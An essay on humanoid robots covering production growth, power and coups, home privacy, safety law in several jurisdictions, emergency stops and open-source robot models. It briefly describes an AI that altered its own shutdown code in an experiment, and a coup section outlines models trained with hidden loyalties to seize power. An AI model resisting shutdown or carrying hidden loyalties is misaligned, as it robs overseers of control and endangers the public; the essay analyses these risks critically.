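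Doubling soon produces very large numbers. Suppose that makers build 100,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. The total number built after n years is

100,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is about 819 million after 13 years and 1.64 billion after 14. The total passes one billion during the fourteenth year.

Now suppose that output doubles every six months, starting from 50,000 in the first half-year. After seven years the total is again about 819 million, and it passes one billion in the first half of the eighth year. The table also includes a slower case.

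| Output doubles every | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years | Total passes one billion in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 51 million | 52 billion | Year 8 |
| 1 year | 3.1 million | 102 million | Year 14 |
| 2 years | 1.1 million | 7.5 million | Year 25 |

Wear and tear would make little difference while the doubling lasted. If output doubled every year and every robot broke down after five years, about 97% of all the robots ever built would still be working, because nearly all of them would be less than five years old. This depends on the doubling continuing. Humanoid shipments roughly tripled in 2026, but that growth started from a tiny market and relied on ordinary factories staffed by people, so it isn't evidence of robots building robots.

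### What could slow the doubling?

Energy supply would probably become a problem early. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations and grids need so much construction. Powering the robots themselves might be easier than powering the factories, mines and AI, which would use much more electricity. Assuming an average of 200 watts each, a billion robots would need about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year, or around 6% of the electricity the world now generates.

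Binder says that cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown to several times its present size, and that climate change would limit the use of coal and gas before they ran out. An economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. In the table above, that change alone delays the billionth robot by 11 years.

Binder is less worried about minerals. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. He is probably right about weight, since a billion 50-kilogram robots would weigh 50 million tonnes, a small fraction of the steel the world makes in a year. But a cheap input can still be essential. A shortage of magnets, precision gears or chips could hold up production for years while companies opened new mines and built new plants, even if metal were plentiful overall.

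Permits could also slow the build-out, because local authorities can refuse a mine or a power line whoever builds it. Binder replies that the profits would be enormous, so if one state or country refused, another would accept. This is persuasive for factories that can go anywhere, but less so for the most advanced chips, which are made in so few places that a single government could hold up everyone else.

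Even if nobody needs the six robots per person that ten years of six-month doublings would produce, there is room for physical output to double at least three times. Binder points out that bringing the whole world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. But people might not be able to pay for it. If most of them had lost their wages and received nothing in return, the demand would have to come from the owners of the machines or from governments, which might choose to buy weapons rather than houses.

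The argument may be weakest in how it treats the last few tasks that robots can't do. Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This works only if those people can learn the remaining task. A redundant lorry driver can't quickly become a specialist in chip-making equipment, so a few difficult jobs could hold back growth in production for longer than Binder's calculation suggests.

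His claim that hardware is no longer the bottleneck also looks too strong. People have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s, as he says, but in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, expert operators using arms with two-fingered grippers failed about one time in five.

Yearly doubling is therefore a rough upper limit on growth for an economy that has solved nearly every problem of automation, not a forecast for the years just after AGI arrives. Binder expects a confused start, with rising prices for physical goods and perhaps more people working in factories, because everyone would be trying to buy the same machinery at once. Robots could therefore appear to increase employment shortly before they began to reduce it.

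### Why rulers have needed people

Rulers need soldiers to obey orders, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the electricity on, and any of these people can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Employers depend on workers in a similar way, so a strike can force them to negotiate.

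Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability, because governments had to keep people reasonably willing to pay taxes and fight wars. Oil money frees some rulers from relying on taxpayers, and many of them give little weight to what the public wants. Binder thinks full automation could put any government in the same position.

Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, since it has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy with strong courts and parties when it found the oil. Institutions that are already strong can probably survive after a government stops needing its citizens' labour, but Norway's example is less encouraging for countries where institutions are weak.

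Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined a more sudden danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the broad support that coups have needed until now. In one of their scenarios, a head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. In another, a developer trains a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys. In a third, a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design.

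Much of this concerns software, but a coup usually also needs armed people in the right buildings, and robots could replace them. A hidden loyalty would be especially dangerous in robots that all run the same model because, like a security flaw, it could affect the whole fleet. Using robots would also make a plot easier to hide, since fewer people would have to know about it. If each participant had an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan, a plot of 1,000 people would almost certainly be discovered, while a plot of 20 would have about an 82% chance of staying secret.

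There are good reasons to doubt that this could happen soon. Today's robots can't reliably tidy an unfamiliar room, let alone control a hostile crowd. A government would need years to buy enough capable robots, and the existing army, the courts and the opposition could watch it happen. The robots would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts. Human soldiers have obeyed many orders they should have refused, so robots could even be an obstacle to a coup if their makers trained them to refuse unlawful orders and outsiders could verify that training.

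The gradual replacement of police and soldiers with robots deserves more attention than a sudden one. A democratic government could have respectable reasons to introduce the robots, such as reducing casualties or making up for a shortage of recruits. Each purchase might look harmless, but the remaining human police and soldiers might eventually be too few to stop a ruler by refusing orders.

The balance between employers and workers could shift in the same gradual way. A warehouse where robots do 80% of the work can keep most of its operations going through a strike. But its owner may instead become dependent on the company that supplies the robots' model or cloud service. Liu notes that such a supplier can shape what robots do at many sites without owning any of them, while the effects on jobs and safety appear at each site. A supplier that raised its prices or withdrew its model could put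 as much pressure on an employer as a union can.

Robots could also change the balance of power between countries. Binder points out that if an automated economy doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The same lead would mean 16 times the production if the economy doubled every six months, but only twice if it doubled every two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race, and whether a country could be late to AGI and still win industrially. China's 97% share of humanoid shipments gives that question some practical relevance, though most of those robots are for entertainment or research and don't expand its industry. Greater production also doesn't translate directly into power, because a country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one.

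### A robot that watches the home

A government or company can also gain power over people by knowing what they do in private. According to the litigator writing on Mondaq, a current humanoid can record conversations, video of every room it enters, and people's faces and the way they walk, as well as the floor plan and the household's routine. A phone or smart speaker collects some of this, but a robot doing chores also moves through private rooms such as the bathroom.

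Developers have a strong reason to keep such recordings, because data from real homes is scarce. A company with thousands of robots in customers' homes could collect more in an afternoon than the roughly 400 hours used to train π0.5. It could process some of the data on the robot and delete the rest, but it would lose the data its competitors most want.

When a remote operator takes over 1X's NEO robot to finish a chore, the operator sees inside the home through the robot's cameras. The buyer may have agreed to this, but a visitor or a child probably hasn't.

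Evidence of actual spying by robots is still limited. The flaw in Shark's vacuum cleaners and the data reports from Unitree's G1 show that outsiders or makers can get information from a robot, but not how often anyone abuses this access. That would be hard to find out, because people may never know that a robot has spied on them.

American privacy law covers parts of the problem. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects data such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and a federal rule requires parents' consent before a company collects data from children under 13. The Mondaq article counts about 20 different state privacy regimes, none designed for a machine that moves around a home and records continuously. The lawyer who wrote it expects lawsuits over home robots to follow those journalists and voice actors filed in May 2026 over recordings of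 their voices. No court has yet tested such a claim over a humanoid robot.

### Becoming attached to a machine

People may also come to depend on a robot emotionally. The most careful studies of companion robots involve much simpler machines than humanoids. In an Australian trial led by Wendy Moyle and published in 2017, 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes received a robotic toy seal called Paro that responds to touch, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. People engaged more with the working seal than with the switched-off one. The working seal also improved their mood compared with usual care, but it was no better than the switched-off seal at reducing agitation.

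This suggests that a physical companion can comfort people and that some of the comfort doesn't depend on the machine doing anything clever. The trial measured benefits over ten weeks of short sessions and wasn't designed to test whether people become dependent on a robot that stays in their home for years, talks fluently and remembers what they tell it. China has proposed a rule on emotional dependence, but for humanoids such dependence is still mostly a future concern.

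Children who become attached to a robot can lose it when its maker fails. Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800, held conversations through its maker's servers. When the company, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, it warned that the robots would stop working, and parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. Embodied later offered software that let owners with some technical skill keep their robots running.

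A household robot could also create a more practical kind of dependence. Someone who relies on one to get out of bed would lose both care and companionship if the maker closed down or raised the subscription price beyond what they could afford. They would also find it hard to object to the robot's cameras.

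## What safety tests must a robot pass before it is sold?

No single test decides whether a general-purpose robot can go on sale. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but it often lets makers check their own robots. The United States relies mostly on recalls and lawsuits after something goes wrong. Neither requires a robot to reach a minimum score on tests like RoboColosseum or ASIMOV.

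Suppose a company wants to start selling a home humanoid in the EU in March 2027. The robot is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and walks on two legs. A VLA controls its arms. The model doesn't learn while the robot works, but the company sends out a new version every month. A separate camera system, also trained by machine learning, slows the arms when a person comes near. Several EU laws would apply to this robot:

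| EU law | What it requires of the maker | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Sell only safe consumer products, monitor them and correct faults | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report security flaws that attackers are using; later, build in security and supply updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom a defective product harms | To products sold after 9 December 2026 |
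| Machinery Regulation | Assess the risks and meet a list of safety requirements | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements due to join the Machinery Regulation | Meet duties modelled on the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |

### A machine or a household appliance?

The main safety law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. It defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and "a specific application". The definition does not mention robots, but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, concludes that they will normally meet it unless an exclusion applies.

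The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but it is unclear from the text whether a humanoid that loads the dishwasher is a household appliance. If it is, the company would instead have to meet the radio-equipment rules and the General Product Safety Regulation. Those also require a safe product, but they lack the Machinery Regulation's detailed provisions on machines that learn.

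AiMOGA, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, says its humanoid Mornine was the first to obtain EU certificates for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). The testing company TÜV Rheinland did the assessments. The machinery certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety, but a robot can be safe in these respects and still make a bad decision in an unfamiliar kitchen.

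### What the maker has to show

If the imagined humanoid counts as machinery, the company starts with a risk assessment. It has to consider the robot's intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a child hanging from an arm. It must then remove each hazard by design if possible, protect people from the hazards that remain, and warn users about any risk still left.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation also has a long list of specific requirements. Several bear directly on a home humanoid:

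- The robot must be stable enough not to fall over.
- A power cut or a lost network connection must not create a dangerous situation.
- The control system must withstand hacking attempts that the maker could reasonably foresee.
- The robot must record changes to its software, and a log of safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload.

Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must meet further requirements. People must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also show its operators what it is about to do, and why, in a way they can understand. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The control system must keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space".

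That last requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. If the company defines the task as housework and the space as the home, the limit rules out very little, but if it defines the task as loading the dishwasher, the customer loses most of what they paid for. Lawyers writing on Mondaq similarly argue that general-purpose robots blur the line between an intended purpose and open-ended use.

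The regulation sets no pass mark for any of this. It follows what Mahler describes as the EU's New Approach, in which the law states the safety objectives and companies choose the technical means. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to have met the requirements that standard covers. If present technology cannot meet an objective, the company must get as close as it can, a provision that could matter for two-legged robots.

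### Who checks the robot?

For most machines, the maker assesses its own design, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No authority or independent laboratory has to see the product in these cases, though many shoppers probably take the mark for official approval.

An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess any learning system in the machine that has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function. It can do this by examining a specimen of the design, approving and monitoring the maker's quality system, or checking each machine individually. It does not assess the rest of the robot.

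The VLA controls how the imagined humanoid carries a kettle, but it probably needs no outside assessment, because its function is housework rather than injury prevention. The camera system does have a safety function, because it slows the arms near people. If the company replaced it with a conventional sensor that uses no machine learning, perhaps no outsider would have to examine any of the robot's AI. That might be a good engineering choice, since a simple sensor is easier to verify. But the company alone would still be responsible for checking the VLA, even though one mistake could scald somebody.

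It is also unclear whether the camera system is self-evolving, since the company trained it once and then fixed its parameters. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the vast majority of deployed AI systems work this way. Read narrowly, "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek favours a broader reading that considers what a system can do as well as when it learns. This reading would bring testing companies more work, but it could still be correct.

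About ten weeks before the regulation was due to apply, a company still could not be sure from official guidance whether it needed a notified body. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group approved the first four chapters of the European Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. They cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. In October the editors had still not agreed on the part about AI safety functions. Even the finished guide won't be legally binding.

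### How the Omnibus changed the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on makers of "high-risk" AI. Originally, AI that served as a safety component of a machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it took effect on 27 July 2026, so most of the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery.

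The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, and its duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Older commentary gives a different timetable. For example, *The regulation of consumer robotics*, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in March 2026, gives August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties for AI in products, though it mentions a possible delay.

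This change was among the most contentious parts of the negotiations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Supporters argued that two overlapping sets of rules would duplicate work and hold back innovation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should now need one conformity assessment rather than two. It adds that the level of protection will depend on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

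A robot that goes on sale in March 2027 could therefore be on the market for 17 months before the new AI requirements apply, though the existing machinery requirements would still cover it.

Even then, the new requirements might not apply to the robot's VLA. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if product law also requires a third-party assessment. If that condition still applies, a narrow reading of "self-evolving" could exempt a robot with fixed parameters from both that assessment and the AI requirements.

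The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component, but it is unclear whether the new definition covers the AI model that runs a household robot. The explanatory text excludes AI meant only for automation or convenience, which could describe a model that does chores. But the definition itself still includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a model that fails while the robot is carrying boiling water could scald someone. A court may eventually have to settle the question.

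Parts of the AI Act still apply directly to a home humanoid. If the robot reads its owner's emotions, that function probably falls under a separate list of high-risk uses, with duties that apply from 2 December 2027. A robot that talks must also make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. If a home humanoid counted as a household appliance, the Omnibus's exception for machinery would not help its maker, because radio equipment stays on the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties can apply in full.

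### Updates, security flaws and injured customers

Under EU machinery law, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and has to assess it again, but the definition is narrow. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

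The company's monthly updates probably don't qualify, because it planned them. The company must still keep the robot safe, and its risk assessment must cover changes in behaviour that it intended and could foresee at the time of sale. But the twelfth version of the model may reach thousands of kitchens without an outsider having examined it. The lawyers on Mondaq warn that a robot that complied on delivery may stop complying after its next update.

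They also say that a business that fine-tunes a robot's model could become its manufacturer through a substantial modification. But the definition of a substantial modification doesn't fit fine-tuning very well. If fine-tuning made a robot willing to hand hot coffee to a toddler, the hazard would be new, but the change might not count as substantial because no guard or stabiliser would fix it. Private owners who modify their robots for their own use are exempt from the manufacturer's duties even if the modification is substantial.

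The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the sort of security failures researchers have found in Unitree's robots and a Hookii lawnmower. Companies must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. From December 2027, new products must also be secure by design, and makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The first units of the imagined robot go on sale before the design rules take effect, but cybersecurity rules for radio equipment already apply.

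The Product Liability Directive, which EU countries had to turn into national law by 9 December 2026, sets out who pays after an injury. It treats software, including AI models, as a product, except for some open-source software. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harm caused by its failure to supply security updates.

Suppose the robot scalds a visitor and nobody can explain why the VLA moved the arm as it did. The visitor would normally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn. Under the directive, a court can presume either or both of these if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The court can also presume a defect if the company breached mandatory safety rules or withheld evidence it had been ordered to disclose. The company can try to rebut these presumptions,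 so it has a reason to test the VLA thoroughly and keep records, even where no notified body requires it.

### What the robot standards test

Much of the practical detail is in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Standard | Robots covered | What it deals with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Guards, stops, speed and force limits, reliability of safety controls | Revised in 2025 |
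| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Collisions, instability, incorrect autonomous decisions | Published in 2014; ISO later began a revision to cover service robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Hazards of machines that fall without active control | Committee draft |

None of these standards fully covers a humanoid that walks around a home, though ISO 13482 comes closest. The British standards body BSI notes that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. ISO limits the new balancing standard to industrial environments, so it would apply to a humanoid in a warehouse but not to the same machine in a flat. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM argues that existing standards still overlook dynamic stability,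 emotional influence and untrained users.

The gap will probably last for some time. Work on the balancing standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication would come around mid-2028, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a robot parts supplier that belongs to the working group. The German standards body DIN lists the document as a planned European standard. The standard's scope excludes some conditions, including extreme climates and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids. ISO is also working on safety requirements common to industrial robots and to service robots for people of any age or ability, but that document is only a working draft.

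Some of the tests are simple. For industrial robots that share a space with people, ISO publishes limits on contact force for different parts of the body. When a robot slowly presses against someone, the limit is 140 newtons for a hand and 65 for the face. A tester can measure the force by making the robot press on an instrument. A robot running a fixed program will hit the instrument in much the same way every time. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) may not, so the result is more useful if a separate controller limits the force regardless of what movement the model outputs.

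Reliability is harder to demonstrate. A common target for safety controls in industrial robots, Performance Level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. "Dangerous" here means that the protection wouldn't work when somebody needed it, which doesn't always lead to an injury. If 100,000 home robots each worked four hours a day, a system that only just met this target would have about

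100,000 × 4 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000 = 146

dangerous failures a year across the fleet. To demonstrate the target with 95% confidence by testing alone, the company would need about three million hours without a failure, or 1,000 robots running day and night for four months. It would arguably have to start again after each monthly update.

Engineers avoid such long trials for conventional safety circuits by calculating reliability from the failure rates of the parts and how they connect. They can't do this for a learned network, because its mistakes don't come from parts wearing out. It therefore makes sense to keep the learned model out of the safety function where possible. The lawyers on Mondaq also recommend a simple, verifiable safety layer that the AI cannot override.

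### Why cutting the power may not be safe

A factory robot bolted to the floor can usually stop safely by braking its joints and cutting the power to its motors. A two-legged robot uses its motors to balance, so it falls if they lose power.

Treat the 1.7-metre humanoid as a rigid, uniform rod that tips over from its feet. The speed of its head when it reaches the floor is

v = √(3 × g × h) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

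where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the robot's height. That is about 25 kilometres an hour. When a technician has to work close to an industrial robot to program it, the usual speed limit is 0.25 metres per second, 28 times slower. The fall would release about 500 joules, as much as dropping a 60-kilogram weight from 85 centimetres. A real robot might fold at the knees and hit the floor more slowly. But if it fell stiffly from a lean of five degrees, a person next to it would have little more than a second to get out of the way.

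Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on while the machine holds still. For a humanoid, a category 1 stop might mean crouching or sitting down before the motors switch off.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows this approach. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. The regulation also requires that no moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, falls when the power fails. If a humanoid lost power while carrying a pan of hot oil, it would have to keep hold of the pan as well as stay upright.

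A humanoid robot needs working motors, sensors and balance software to sit down safely, and a fault in any of these may be the reason somebody pressed the emergency stop button. A switch that cuts power directly to the motors would stop the robot even if its AI had altered its own shutdown code, as happened in Palisade's robot-dog experiment. But a walking humanoid that lost power could fall on the person who pressed the switch, with a weight of 60 kilograms.

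One compromise is a small separate controller that can only lower the robot, with a hard-wired timer that cuts the power a couple of seconds later whether or not the robot has sat down. An arm could keep hurting somebody during that delay. Brakes or dampers in the joints would slow a fall, and a lighter robot would do less damage if it fell. A wide, heavy, wheeled base avoids most of the problem, which is a good reason to prefer wheels in homes without stairs.

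### The United States, China and South Korea

Other countries rely less on a broad safety assessment before sale.

| Place | Safety check before a home humanoid goes on sale | Rules aimed at humanoids | If it hurts someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The maker's own assessment, plus a notified body for some learning safety systems | None yet, though general AI requirements for machinery are due by August 2028 | Recalls, and liability law that can presume a defect |
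| United States | No federal safety approval | No federal safety standard | Reports to the regulator, recalls and lawsuits |
| China | General product rules | A standards system, and a proposed mandatory ethics standard | Recalls and product liability |
| South Korea | General product rules; the AI Basic Act requires no approval | None for home humanoids, though outdoor robots need certification to use pavements | Recalls and product liability |

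In the United States, a home robot with Wi-Fi needs authorisation as radio equipment, which mainly concerns radio emissions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve such robots before sale. Children's products must be tested by an outside laboratory, so a small toy robot can face a stricter check before sale than a 60-kilogram humanoid for adults. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours. Most recalls are voluntary, but if a company refuses, the commission can order one after a hearing.

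The Occupational Safety and Health Administration oversees the safety of robots at work. It has no standard specifically for robots, but employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. That duty covers staff who test a humanoid in a laboratory but doesn't extend to the family that later buys it. Families depend mainly on the maker's fear of recalls and lawsuits, which restrains a large company more than a start-up that could go bankrupt after one serious accident.

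China has begun writing standards for humanoid robots. The standards system it published in early 2026 covers six areas, one of which is safety and ethics. It is closer to a plan than a test, and many Chinese national standards are only recommendations. In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it was switched on, and a user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, according to Global Times. Users could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. Each robot would also carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, and its owner's data would have to be permanently erased before it was scrapped.

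An inspector could check the button or the identifier in minutes, but testing whether a robot encourages emotional dependence would be much harder, because dependence may develop over months of conversation. The ministry was only asking for comments on a plan to develop the standard, so manufacturers don't yet have a final text. As reported, the standard would mainly cover privacy and relationships with users, and would not specify how hard a robot may hit someone or how it should fall.

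South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including health care, transport and hiring. Housework isn't on the list, so these requirements probably wouldn't apply to a home humanoid unless it also did something like medical care. If the robot used generative AI to talk, the company would have to tell users. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

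An older South Korean law offers a more concrete example. Since November 2023, it has allowed outdoor robots, such as delivery machines, on pavements if they pass a safety certification. They can weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour. Such a test is easier to design because the robot has a narrow job in a familiar setting. A humanoid that did many different household chores would need a much broader test.

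### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Much can depend on a company's own safety staff, as a dispute at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, shows. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that it had dismissed him that September for raising safety concerns.

According to his complaint, he warned executives that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door while an employee was nearby, and that Figure showed investors a safety plan and then gutted it after they invested.

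Figure denies this. It said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations were false and it would discredit them in court. No court had tested either account when the case became public. Even a ruling on why Gruendel lost his job might not establish how dangerous the robots were, since an employee can raise a reasonable concern that turns out to be mistaken.

If his account is accurate, Figure could weaken its safety plan without breaking any American rule on approval before sale, because no such rule covered its robots. The EU's rules would have required a written risk assessment that authorities could demand to see, but Figure's own staff would still have written the assessment for most of the robot.

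## How can open distribution bypass safety testing?

A company that sells a finished robot is responsible for the whole machine, even if its own staff do most of the checking. Open distribution can leave nobody with that responsibility. One company may publish the model, another may sell the body, and the owner may retrain the model and install it in the body at home. Even if both companies tested their own parts, neither has tested the robot the owner put together.

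Developers can publish five parts of a robot, with different consequences for testing:

| What the developer publishes | What anyone can then change | Tests that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to a scene and an instruction | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Training code | The same, with less effort | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| Training data | What a new model learns | None directly |
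| Control software | Speed and force limits, balance, stopping | Tests of contact force, stability and emergency stops |
| Hardware designs | Weight, strength, brakes and wiring | Nearly every test of the machine |

Most releases are only partly open. Physical Intelligence has published weights for π0.5, but not the whole system. According to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the missing parts include the one that predicts subtasks such as "pick up the plate", which a person or a filter could check before the arm moves. The released version turns commands directly into movements, so anyone who wants this safety check has to build it.

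If a separate controller limits a robot arm's speed and force, a new model can't make the arm hit any harder than those limits allow. But an owner who can rewrite the control software can raise the limits, so publishing that software may add more to the risk of a violent collision than publishing the model's weights does.

### What comes with the main robot models

Physical Intelligence released π0 in February 2025 in a collection called openpi, and added its successor, π0.5, that September. The company wanted anyone to be able to adapt π0 to their own robots and tasks, and warned that it "may or may not work for you" (Physical Intelligence, 2025). Nvidia publishes the GR00T models and sells the chips that run them.

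| Release | Date | Licence | What the developer states about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | February 2025 | Apache 2.0, plus Google's Gemma terms | The announcement describes no safety tests |
| GR00T N1.6 | Late 2025 | NSCL V1, an Nvidia licence | Not tested for critical uses that need functional safety |
| GR00T N1.7 | April 2026 | Nvidia's open model licence | The announcement gives no safety results |
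| Nvidia's reference humanoid | June 2026 | None given in the announcement | A remote emergency stop, but no safety tests described |

Functional safety means that protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. Nvidia's *Safety & Security*, published with GR00T N1.6, makes users solely responsible for adding guardrails if they use the model where functional safety matters. For N1.7, Nvidia (2026) advertised that commercial licensing "enables production deployments today" in packaging, inspection and material handling. But Nvidia tells developers in the model's technical description to test it further, with data from the intended use, before deploying it. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, which accompanies a version fine-tuned for a particular task, also leaves developers to deal with unforeseen misuse.

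Nvidia can't test its model on every robot, so this division of labour is reasonable when the developer is a factory with safety engineers, but it works badly for a hobbyist who has none. Nvidia could still report how often the model obeys dangerous instructions when controlling one standard robot arm, which would give everyone a starting point.

Even the licence can be unclear. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, the Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out that the code page for N1.7 listed the licence as Apache 2.0, while the model card listed Nvidia's own. The difference matters because Apache 2.0 puts hardly any limits on use, whereas the 2025 version of Nvidia's licence withdrew the rights of anyone who removed a model's guardrails without a similar replacement. Such a clause gives Nvidia grounds to act if it finds out, but it doesn't physically prevent anyone from removing the guardrails.

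The next model, Nvidia's GR00T 2, may be much easier to adapt. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced it as a "world action model" because it predicts how its actions will change the scene. Nvidia reports that across 50 tasks it succeeded 71% of the time on average after one demonstration of each task, and 95% after five. Nvidia also reports that with no demonstrations it completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, which could mean a single success in many attempts. As of mid-November, the weights were due in December and Nvidia had not announced a licence (Maldonado, 2026, *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*). If these figures hold up, teaching a robot a new task could take minutes of demonstration, compared with the one to 20 hours of recordings that Physical Intelligence needed for π0.

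Hugging Face's LeRobot is a free software library, licensed under Apache 2.0, that makes models like these easier to train and run. It already supports π0.5, and Nvidia has added GR00T N1.7. Users can pair models and robots from different makers, so they wouldn't learn much about the safety of one pairing from testing another.

### Robots that anyone can build

People can also download designs for a robot's body. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) presents a two-legged robot made from 3D-printed and off-the-shelf parts that cost about $2,500, roughly half the price of Unitree's R1. The release includes assembly instructions, the software that runs the robot, and environments for training it.

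Chi, Liao and colleagues at Berkeley have published a similar design in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, which argues that expensive, closed hardware is holding their field back. Their robot costs about $5,000, and its largest printed parts fit in an ordinary desktop 3D printer, according to eWeek's *This $5,000 Berkeley Humanoid Can Be Built With a Desktop 3D Printer*.

Asimov v1, from Menlo Research, is bigger, at 1.2 metres tall and 35 kilograms. Open Source For You's *Asimov V1 Open Sources Humanoid Robotics Development* reports that the company has published the robot's mechanical and electrical designs, simulation model, onboard software and parts list. The reported licences let people alter the designs, but any altered versions they distribute must generally carry the same terms. A kit costs $15,000, according to eWeek's *$15K Humanoid Robot Kit Aims to Bring Bipedal Robotics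 to the Masses*.

A CE mark applies to a finished machine, so design files can't carry one. Two people who print the same robot may also end up with different machines if one uses a weaker plastic or wires the emergency stop incorrectly.

Nvidia's reference humanoid is open in a narrower sense. Buyers can use and alter Nvidia's published software, but the body is a version of Unitree's H2, which Unitree supplies. Nvidia (2026) describes a robot nearly 6 feet tall that weighs 150 pounds (68 kilograms), with five-fingered hands and arms that can each carry 7 kilograms, or 15 at peak. Nvidia intends it for laboratories such as those at Stanford and ETH Zurich. EU machinery law excludes machines built specifically for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. If this exclusion covered the robot, its makers would not have to carry out the assessment required for ordinary sale.

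### From a download to a kitchen

A hobbyist in Lyon who wants a humanoid to load her dishwasher could download an open model, fine-tune it on recordings of her kitchen and install it on a robot she has bought.

The company that published the model hasn't sold a machine, and the weights aren't a safety component unless the company meant them to perform a safety function. The Machinery Regulation therefore doesn't require an assessment of the weights, and no other EU law requires the company to test how a robot will behave when it runs them. Hosting the file doesn't by itself make a site responsible for the file's cybersecurity, nor does downloading it oblige the hobbyist to test anything.

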